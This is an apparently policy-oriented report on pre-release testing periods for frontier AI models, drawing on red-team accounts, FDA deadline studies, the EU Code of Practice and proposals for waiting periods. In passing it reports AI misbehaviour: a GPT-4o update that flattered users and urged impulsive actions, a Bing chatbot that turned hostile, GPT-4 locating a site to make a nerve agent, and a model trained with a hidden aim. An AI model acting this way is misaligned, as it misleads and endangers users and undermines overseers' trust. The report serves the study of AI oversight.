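A discovery made two months into testing may still have needed that time. A specialist may have joined late, or the tester may have needed a later version of the model or a tool that did not exist at the start. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He then connected the model to plug-ins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Without the plug-ins, more days of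 testing would not have revealed that last step, however many were added. Murgia doesn't date White's discovery, and nothing public connects it with the statement about two months.

During the six months of testing, OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain GPT-4, a benefit that extra staff could not have supplied. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who examined military cyberattacks, and other security testers found that the model's responses became considerably safer over that period.

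The GPT-4 case is decent evidence that a few days would have been too short for testing as OpenAI organised it in 2022. It is much weaker evidence about a larger team with prepared tests in 2025 or 2026. Its central claim also comes from one unnamed person's memory of events roughly two years earlier.

### METR's expectation that o3 could score higher

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR on the record as saying that it evaluated o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds". METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. It also said that testing a model's abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

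This is a prediction about a score, though, and METR did not report missing any particular danger. The prediction also involves two shortages, of time and of scaffolding. They overlap, since testers need time to build a better scaffold, as METR's experience with o1-preview showed. But a team that arrived with a good scaffold could have learned more about o3 in three weeks than a team with a simple one would have learned in six.

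Now that o3 is public, METR or anyone else could check the prediction by continuing to improve the scaffold for a couple of months and recording how much the score changed. If the measured time horizon rose by a few minutes, three weeks was long enough for that purpose. If it doubled, OpenAI got a seriously misleading picture from the short test. The experiments with token budgets are the closest existing evidence, but they varied the amount of computing, not calendar time.

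### Problems that surfaced after release

The critics would have a much stronger case if they could list problems that users found after release and that testers, already looking for them with a suitable test, would have found with more time. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because companies seldom explain publicly why their tests missed something.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a fair candidate for a case where short testing missed a problem. Soon after it opened to early users in February 2023, some reported that it turned hostile or declared its love for them in long conversations. After the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended, and it then limited each session to five turns. Longer test conversations would plausibly have exposed the same behaviour. But a tester can ask 15 questions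 in an hour, so Microsoft could have tested conversations of that length without adding a day to the testing.

OpenAI's misconfigured health evaluations of GPT-6 Astra fit the critics' argument better. OpenAI corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them, and might well have caught the mistake with a few more days before the launch. However, the mistake was an error in the tests, not a danger in the model that OpenAI had overlooked.

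The best-documented failure of testing at any AI company suggests the opposite. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI sent ChatGPT's users an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had checked the update and why the checks failed.

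The problem arose in training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, and training makes the kinds of response that score highly more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

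OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review, and it is worth asking of each check whether more days would have helped:

- **Automated tests.** The results "generally looked good", but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Running them for another month would have produced more good results.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** These people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that flatters people can do well on those for as long as the trial lasts.
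- **Hands-on checks by experienced staff.** Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had noticed something in the time they had.

OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over its staff's impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". The company had the warning before the launch but had no rule for acting on it. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement.

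More time could still have helped indirectly. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, and with another few weeks someone might have turned the testers' vague unease into a proper test. OpenAI doesn't say how long the review lasted or mention a fixed launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone was in a hurry. The account is also OpenAI's own, but it is probably reliable on the central point, because admitting that managers launched over their testers' doubts makes the company look bad.

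OpenAI finished rolling out the update to all users on a Friday. By Sunday, it had seen that something was wrong and was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage.

### How often outside findings changed anything

The GPT-4o episode took place inside one company, and outside testers have even less influence over a release. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim complains that companies have no obligation to listen to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, gives the first large count of what happens to outside testers' findings.

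The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the risk and explicitly tied to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

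If a longer testing period turned up ten more significant findings about a model, then at the rate in the study, one or two of them would lead to a change that the public could see and trace to the testers.

That reading may be too harsh on the companies. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the outsiders, counts as not having responded, so companies ignored at most 86% of the findings. They sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a security fix. The count also includes academic papers and other work on models already in use. A finding that reaches a company before launch may have more effect, as the red team's findings did on GPT-4, or less, if the launch date can't move. Casper and colleagues' count would be more useful here if somebody split it by whether each finding arrived before or after release.

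### Drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 the FDA, the American drug regulator, has worked to target times for its decisions on new drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency's targets in 2008 were to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. AI's critics complain about this kind of fall in checking time, and the FDA, unlike an AI company, leaves records that outsiders can study for decades.

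Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn used those records in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, to compare drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. More of the drugs approved in those two months later ran into serious safety problems.

The FDA responded that its own data differed and that it would not approve a drug before the drug was ready. It also pointed out mistakes in the researchers' data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted the mistakes in a letter to the journal but said that the FDA's records contained errors too and that the conclusion survived the corrections. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, in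 the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

The threefold difference rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the argument over approval dates in a database mattered a great deal. If better records moved five of those 13 drugs to the other group, the comparison would become 8 of 83 against 16 of 231, or about 10% against 7%.

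Nardinelli and Lanthier challenged the original study in 2008. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, then covered a longer period and looked at several outcomes, including market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, including when they matched those drugs with similar ones approved at other times. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*.

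Partial support comes from a study of a different kind of deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), which cites both challenges to Carpenter's work, examined approvals around the world at the ends of months, in December and before major holidays. The researchers knew of no regulator with a formal target for year-end output, yet December accounted for about 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in their international sample, compared with just over 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more reported harm, including deaths. The pattern was worse in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had more catching up to do.

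This design answers some of the doubts about the earlier one. Drugs that are hard to judge might be decided closer to a formal deadline because they take longer to review, and they might also cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. The calendar month has less to do with how difficult a drug is to judge. Cohen and colleagues found that December's drugs were no more chemically or functionally novel than others. Adjusting for the disease, market size and priority status did not change the result. They also found no sign that companies timed their applications to land in December.

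### A deadline is different from a short review

These studies don't show that longer checking is safer. If one ordinary drug on the ten-month timetable is approved after five months and another after nine and a half, the second has been under review for nearly twice as long, yet it belongs to the group with more safety problems.

Other figures on new American drugs separate the two effects. After adjusting for the type of drug and other differences, drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, while drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. The most likely explanation is that reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and can take longer when something about the drug is hard to judge.

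Carpenter and colleagues suggest how a deadline might do harm even after months of careful work. Towards the end of a review, officials consult outside advisers, settle what the label should warn about and plan how to manage the remaining risks. Because these steps come last, an approaching deadline leaves less time for them. Officials also risk more immediate blame for missing a deadline, which everybody sees at once, than for making a poor decision, whose harm is uncertain and takes years to appear. Managers at an AI company are in much the same position with a launch date.

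FDA reviewers, though, read the results of drug trials rather than running them. The trials typically last five to ten years, according to Cohen and colleagues, and the applications reporting them can run to 100,000 pages. A rushed review is therefore comparable to a short decision period for an AI model, and the drug studies offer no evidence about how long the tests should take.

When a model was tested for ten days, it may be more useful to ask whether the testers finished their planned work and reported the results before the launch date. A team that did was in a different position from one that the launch date cut off, even if the second team had a month. Unfinished tests, such as those UK AISI could not complete on Astra, are better evidence of harmful haste than the number of days.

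### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Even if somebody compiled the length of testing and the later problems for every major AI model, comparing models tested briefly with those tested for longer could easily give the wrong answer.

Companies tend to test new and riskier models for longer. GPT-4, a new generation, reportedly had up to six months of testing, while a minor update may have a few days. A new generation is also more likely to have a problem that testers miss. The invented figures below cover 200 models, half with short tests and half with long ones.

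| Models in which testers missed a serious problem | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Minor updates | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| New generations | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All models | 16 of 100 (16%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Longer tests missed less for both kinds of model. They seem to miss more in the bottom row because most of the long tests went to the models that were harder to check. Researchers can avoid this mistake if they know which models were riskier from the start, but the people who chose the test lengths know that best.

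Users also have to find a problem before anyone can count it. Suppose two models share a flaw that appears once in 100,000 conversations. In a model that handles ten million conversations a day, the flaw will appear about a hundred times daily and somebody will soon complain. In one that handles a thousand, it will appear about once in a hundred days and may never attract attention. The popular model would look less thoroughly tested, although both have the same flaw. Heather Frase of CSET, who tested GPT-4's ability to help with crimes, told Murgia that risks would keep growing as more people used the technology, because things behave differently in real use. Drug researchers have the same difficulty, and Cohen and colleagues checked their American results against data on how widely people used each drug.

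Problems also take time to appear. When a new American drug runs into a safety problem, the first one typically comes about four years after approval, and roughly three in ten new drugs have had one within ten years. AI companies replace their models far sooner. People have therefore had the least time to discover what testers missed in recent models, and if critics are right that recent tests are shorter, this would make short tests look better than they are. Newer automated tools for finding flaws have the opposite effect, since they may find in a week what nobody would have found in a year with an older model.

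When a company holds back a model because of test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, that success of testing is missing from any list of released models and their faults. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem because they could not see when regulators had rejected a drug.

Figures are also scarce. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports on chemical and biological testing for three models, o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports date from the spring of 2025 and were among the most detailed available. Three reports can show what companies leave out, but they can't establish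 a trend.

METR's record is longer but still short, with 13 entries in *Evaluation reports* from March 2023 to November 2025, ten of them in partnership with a developer. Even these ten aren't all alike. The GPT-4o entry is dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch, and the periods METR published for other models mix access time with working time.

Ten models are far too few. If long tests missed a serious problem in 10% of models and short tests did so in 20%, researchers would need about 200 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Carpenter's corrected comparison covered 314 drugs and showed a threefold difference, and people still argued about the result.

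### Data that would answer the question

With so few models, the most promising approach is to keep testing each one after its release and compare the results with the earlier testing. The same testers would test the same version with the same methods for another eight weeks, and log the date and severity of everything they found. This would take three people working full-time 960 hours. If they found 12 serious problems in the two weeks before release and one more in the next eight, the shorter test caught nearly everything that this kind of testing could catch. If they found ten more, it missed almost half.

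Outsiders would learn more from repeating the exercise on five or six models than from reports that testing took a certain number of days. Each comparison would involve only one model, so how hard that model is to test would no longer distort the result, and its popularity would matter much less. The testers would have to keep a separate record of problems they had learned about from users. The company would have to keep the tested version available and accept that the results might embarrass it.

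Such a trial can't show how often models got the wrong kind of test, as the GPT-4o update did. For that, researchers would need a list of serious problems that emerged after release and the testing records from before it. In 2023, Frase proposed a public ledger of incidents, modelled on the systems for reporting cybersecurity breaches and consumer fraud. Reviewers who did not know how long each model's testing had lasted could decide for each entry whether anyone had tested for the problem, whether more runs of that test would probably have triggered it, and whether a tester had raised it before the launch. Problems that no test covered, or that managers knew of and accepted, are little evidence about whether testing was too short.

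Companies could also run an experiment. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and a company could randomly assign low-risk updates like these to either one or three weeks of testing. Riskier updates would then not systematically get more time. One company would need many years to collect enough cases, but several companies could pool theirs if they agreed on what counts as a serious problem.

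## Setting a minimum number of days

Nobody has run such an experiment, so anyone who writes a minimum testing period into a rule must choose the number without knowing how many more problems each extra day would reveal. Unlike the FDA's deadlines, which hurry reviewers by setting the latest day for a decision, a minimum protects testers' time by setting the earliest. How well it protects them depends on when the count begins and what the company may not do until it ends.

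### Twenty business days in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause very large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under its safety chapter, a company must give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and on how new the testing method is. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods.

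A company could therefore defend a shorter period for a well-tried test, and a tester could ask for a longer one to study a risk that nobody has measured before. The 20 days cover everything from design to analysis, so they correspond more closely to the working period than to the access period. The sentence does not specify a checkpoint or release date, but a separate provision requires a company to finish a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market.

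Besides time, companies must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, information such as earlier test results, computing for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look less able than it is. The testers need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. Time is the only resource with a specified amount. "Adequate" staffing could mean two people or twenty, and a company that hires outside evaluators may rely on their word that they have enough.

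The code also lets a company skip bringing in outsiders for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must raise no materially different danger, score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have either passed the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. So a model from that spring, such as o3, could serve as the comparison without ever being tested under the code, provided the company knew of no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The companies' argument about small changes has the same weakness, because it also depends on somebody having tested the earlier model properly.

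A company may also go ahead without outsiders if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The code also uses 20 business days elsewhere, for an unrelated purpose. It does set a firm interval before release for a document, the safety framework, which describes how a company manages risks. The company must confirm this framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

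Few published testing periods reach 20 business days. Of those miclchen lists from after the code was published, only METR's access to GPT-5 clearly does. It lasted exactly 20 business days, and METR shared its preliminary results on the seventeenth day. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

These short periods don't prove that anyone broke the code, because the companies' own teams may have had longer and the outside testers may have brought finished tests. Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the code, because Apollo lacked time to develop its experiments and companies promise time for that under the code. Anthropic would have met the code only if another team had the time that Apollo lacked or one of the exceptions applied.

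American law has no equivalent. California's SB 53, the law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. It sets no minimum testing period, and its 15-day deadline is for reporting a critical safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 requires an outside audit every year but doesn't specify how long the audit must last.

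The White House also published an Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites it as support for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which he lists among steps for the whole industry. A company could grant such access without testing any model for a particular number of days.

### Waiting before a company uses its own model

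A minimum testing period that ends at product launch comes too late to address the risks of internal use and theft, which METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) discusses. Several proposals from November 2026 therefore put the waiting period before the company's own staff start using the model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out such a rule in detail. The company would send an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days had passed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a different hash, so the auditor can confirm later that the model in use is the one on record without ever holding a copy. Lawmakers would set the wait at 10 days to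 begin with and might raise it to 90. More capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear when many copies work together.

The company could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training, partly because doing so would lead companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

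Requiring an exact fingerprint match can discourage repairs. If testers find a problem on the eighth day of a ten-day wait and the company retrains the model to remove it, the repaired model has a new hash and, on a strict reading, starts a new ten-day wait. Under a 90-day rule, a late repair could add three months. The company would then have a reason to play the problem down or cover it with a filter outside the model. A looser rule could count the days from any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one in use, but somebody would have to judge the similarity, and the company knows the model best.

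Amodei's proposal, published on 30 November, sets a longer wait but restricts fewer uses. According to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models, and a government agency could extend this period substantially. Staff could presumably use the model for other work during the wait, which annawang's rule would forbid. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

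### Time to test and time to slow down

A wait can give testers time to examine a model, or it can slow the development of the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mainly wants the wait to slow development, and describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The two aims are connected, since Amodei argues for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But a wait can slow development even if nobody tests the model during it.

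If the purpose is testing, the wait has to be long enough for the slowest test that matters. Based on UK AISI's published timings, Anthropic's 14 days would at best cover the quicker rounds. The EU code's 20 business days would leave expert red-teamers zero to two weeks, because they start two to four weeks in. Sixty days would probably be enough for the red-teamers, but would barely fit an eight-week laboratory study like the one with 153 beginners, and only if the researchers had recruited everyone beforehand.

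If a minimum testing period is meant to slow development, it has to restrict the company's own research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an informal post from 2026, opposes holding back public releases unless the company also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. During such a delay, a company can use the model to build a better one.

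In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such waits would slow progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They used a model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it, developed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland reported the group's own estimates.

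| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
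| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays stay small because the company continues its research with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind. The delays can still be longer than a single wait, presumably because each new model has to wait and the lost progress adds up.

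Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra "year or two" he hopes for. Each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. At the 60-day rate, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days, and it would probably take longer because the delay added per day seems to shrink as the wait grows.

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland calls the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

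Someone who only wants to slow development could limit computing directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing, sort it by purpose and publish each purpose's share, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their illustration, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The same logs would help enforce a waiting period, because they record who used which model and when. The hash would show when the wait began, and an auditor could check the logs for any use of the model before it ended.

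### Who decides when testing is finished

A rule can also end testing when the work is finished instead of on a date. Charnock and colleagues compare fixed, flexible and continuous assessments in their paper on embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access much like that of its staff.

A fixed period lets both sides plan staff, desks and security. But they have to choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems, and the review ends on the agreed date even if questions remain. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic came to about 15 working days, five fewer than the EU code's 20, and its one evaluator still found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator with inside access may well learn more in 15 days than one with only a remote connection to the model learns in 20. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research could not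 question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and four extra days at OpenAI could not make up for that.

A flexible assessment lasts until the evaluators meet conditions agreed in advance, such as completing a list of tests or answering each question to a set level of confidence. This gives them time to debug a faulty test and rerun it. However, the costs are harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about whether there is enough evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to agree to any extension. Either would suit a review of a company's monitoring. Before a product launch, though, a company that could refuse an extension would in effect have a fixed period again.

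Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with flexible reviews as a stopgap, because companies change their models and safeguards so often that the findings of a one-off review soon go out of date. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keep permanent teams at banks with assets above $500 billion. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the company, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings from time to time.

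The total number of days is meaningless for resident evaluators, who are always at the company. But their presence doesn't guarantee them any time with the finished model. If the company releases a model three days after completing it, the evaluators have three days with the final version, although they know the company's systems much better than a newcomer would.

A waiting period can also end when a condition is met. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. The rule is meant to make companies open about what they have built, and Brinton acknowledges that it would not slow development enough by itself. It could also shorten testing, because a company's researchers could not use its best model until the model was released.

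Someone has to judge whether a safety-based condition has been met. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking a model are unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment science. A minimum number of days avoids these disputes because it doesn't depend on the test results.

Lawmakers could, for example, bar a company from releasing a model until 20 days have passed or testers have finished an agreed list of tests, whichever comes later. If the tests take 12 days, the company waits eight days longer than they require. If they take 34, the testers get 14 days that a plain 20-day rule wouldn't guarantee. The combined rule could still miss problems that the list doesn't test for. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on the tests that the company required, because none of them measured sycophancy.

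### Meeting the minimum without more testing

A company can meet a minimum testing period without giving testers that long with the model it releases. Suppose a law requires 20 business days of outside access before release. A company gives testers an early checkpoint on the first day, replaces it on the sixteenth with the version it plans to sell, and launches after the twentieth. It has obeyed the law, but the testers have had only five days with the product. The company may not have intended to cheat, since models do change late. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but no more than a week with the version used for its main results.

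Days can also pass without any testing. A tester may spend the first week waiting for a login, or for answers about how the company trained the model. A company that finishes a model in October but won't have enough computers to serve customers until January could meet a 60-day minimum without testing the model or delaying its release.

A company can also meet a minimum number of days with less testing by using fewer testers, because a rule written in days counts one full-time tester the same as ten. The EU code lets a company rely on outside evaluators' assurances about their own staffing, and a small organisation that depends on the company for access has little reason to admit that it is understaffed.

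A minimum could shorten some tests. Managers who would have given a risky model eight weeks may settle for four once that is the official minimum, and if something goes wrong they can point out that they followed the rule.

Lawmakers can close most of these gaps by requiring a hash that ties the waiting period to one version of the model, a dated log of the work that shows idle days, and a record of hours that shows whether the team is too small. Each of these measures depends on more evidence from inside the company and someone with the skill to check it.

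### Why a date may still be worth having

An official can check whether a company met a plain minimum number of days by comparing two dates, and both are often already public. No expert has to decide whether the testing was good enough, and the company's lawyers have little to dispute.

A minimum also means that testers don't have to argue for time that is already in the schedule. Without one, a tester who needs another week must persuade managers who have already planned a launch, before knowing whether the extra testing will find anything. A manager who wants to launch before the minimum is up has to break a rule in public.

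If a minimum wait applies to every company, none of them falls behind a rival by obeying it. Anthropic could fall behind while it waits 14 days by itself. Amodei expects competitors to copy good practices anyway, partly because companies compete for recruits who care about such practices, but a company can drop a voluntary wait when a rival's launch puts it under pressure.

A minimum also delays harmless models, and it delays repaired versions while people keep using the faulty ones. Exempting small updates and emergency repairs would reduce these delays, but companies would then have a reason to describe large updates as small ones.

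A firm 20-day minimum would not have guaranteed good tests of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. OpenAI could still have sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began, but it would have had to schedule the party at least four weeks away.

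## Reporting effort in units other than days

Researchers, testing organisations and the computer security industry have developed ways to describe testing effort that can replace or supplement a count of days. A company can inflate any one of these descriptions, but inflating several at once without contradicting itself is harder.

### Checklists for what a report should include

STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, is a checklist of 28 items for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. A system card earns one point, half a point or nothing for each item. One item covers how long the company's safety team had to consider the test results before release. Any statement about this earns half a point, and a rough figure earns the full point. The company can give the figure as dates, a number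 of days or full-time-equivalent effort, which converts part-time work into the equivalent number of full-time days.

Weeks and person-days can give very different impressions of the same work. If four people spend a quarter of their time over ten working days interpreting the results, the company can truthfully report either two weeks or ten person-days. If they work on nothing else, it can report two weeks or 40 person-days. A company with a part-time team therefore has an incentive to report weeks, since the figure is the same as for a full-time team.

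Dates are harder to misread than a count of days. In STREAM's fictional sample answer, the tests finish on 23 December, the team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model goes on sale on 25 January. A reader can work out that the discussion took up 14 of the 33 days between the last test and the release.

To get full credit on several other items about effort, a company gives the number of runs behind each score and the limits on tokens or time. It also names the version it tested and estimates how much that version's abilities differed from the released version's. It describes how hard its testers tried to get round the safeguards, for instance by giving the time they spent. In one sample answer, a team spent six weeks on this, or 240 person-hours in total, the equivalent of one person working full time. If the company compares the model with human experts, it reports how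 long the experts had, because rushing them makes the model look more capable than it is. All of this has to appear in one document. A company may withhold dangerous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable items on one laboratory knowledge test, but only 8 of 22 on another. The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. No company fully described its elicitation, the item that covers token and time limits, and none stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. All three reports were published before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect what companies chose to disclose without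 a checklist. The three graders think reports have become more detailed over time.

In the same comparison, the test format mattered more than the number of days. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test in an easier format, in which the model picks a single right answer, and found that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Another month of testing in the easier format would probably have produced the same tie.

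STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a company that ran a poor test and described it fully would get full marks, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. The first version also covers only sets of questions and tasks. It leaves out red-teaming and studies with human participants, which use a large share of expert hours.

### What testers can reach

Testers can do more in a given number of days if the company lets them see more. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one below.

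| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do with the model | Send prompts and read the outputs and written reasoning; use early checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch filters on and off | Train the model further on their own data; see the probability of each token; see how the filters respond | Read and change the model's internal state; set their own training objectives; test the filters directly |
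| What the company tells them | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, outlines of its own test results, how its safeguards work | Detailed methods behind its own tests; the tools and settings of the released product | Full internal test reports; detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
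| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or releases that depend on the results |

Levels 1 and 2 have the same minimum time, but testers can learn far more at level 2. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts will need about 10,000 runs on average to see it once, while one who can see token probabilities can read the 0.01% probability from a single run. This works only for short answers, since a model can phrase a long one in many ways.

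An experiment at Anthropic in early 2025 gives some direct evidence that deeper access helps. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its training data or internal state, did not. This was one failure by one team, so it proves little.

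Charnock and colleagues don't think extra time or information can replace deeper access. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger planted during training, are very hard to find by prompting, even for testers who know a lot about the model.

Companies have granted parts of level 2 at various times, and Charnock and colleagues think all of it is achievable. They found no case as of January 2026 of outsiders testing a company's private model at level 3, and apparently no company had allowed more than 20 business days.

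A company can overstate testers' access by granting permissions they can't make full use of. Testers may be allowed to train the model further but get access only two days before the release, or over a connection too slow for the work. Testers with excellent access may still run weak tests, a limit that the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, wrote it for its members and others to follow. It requires that testers have "sufficient technical access" to assess the evaluation's subject, and recommends that they be able to train a model further if the product's users can. The other conditions cover conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

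SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it meets these conditions. It reports the versions it tested and the period for which it had access. If its access was too limited for a proper assessment, it states this in its public report, along with the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. It accepts funding for some assessments but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but they can't have unfavourable findings removed. A standard of "sufficient" depends heavily on testers being willing to complain in public about companies whose cooperation they will need again.

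### Hours, testers and the effort to break a safeguard

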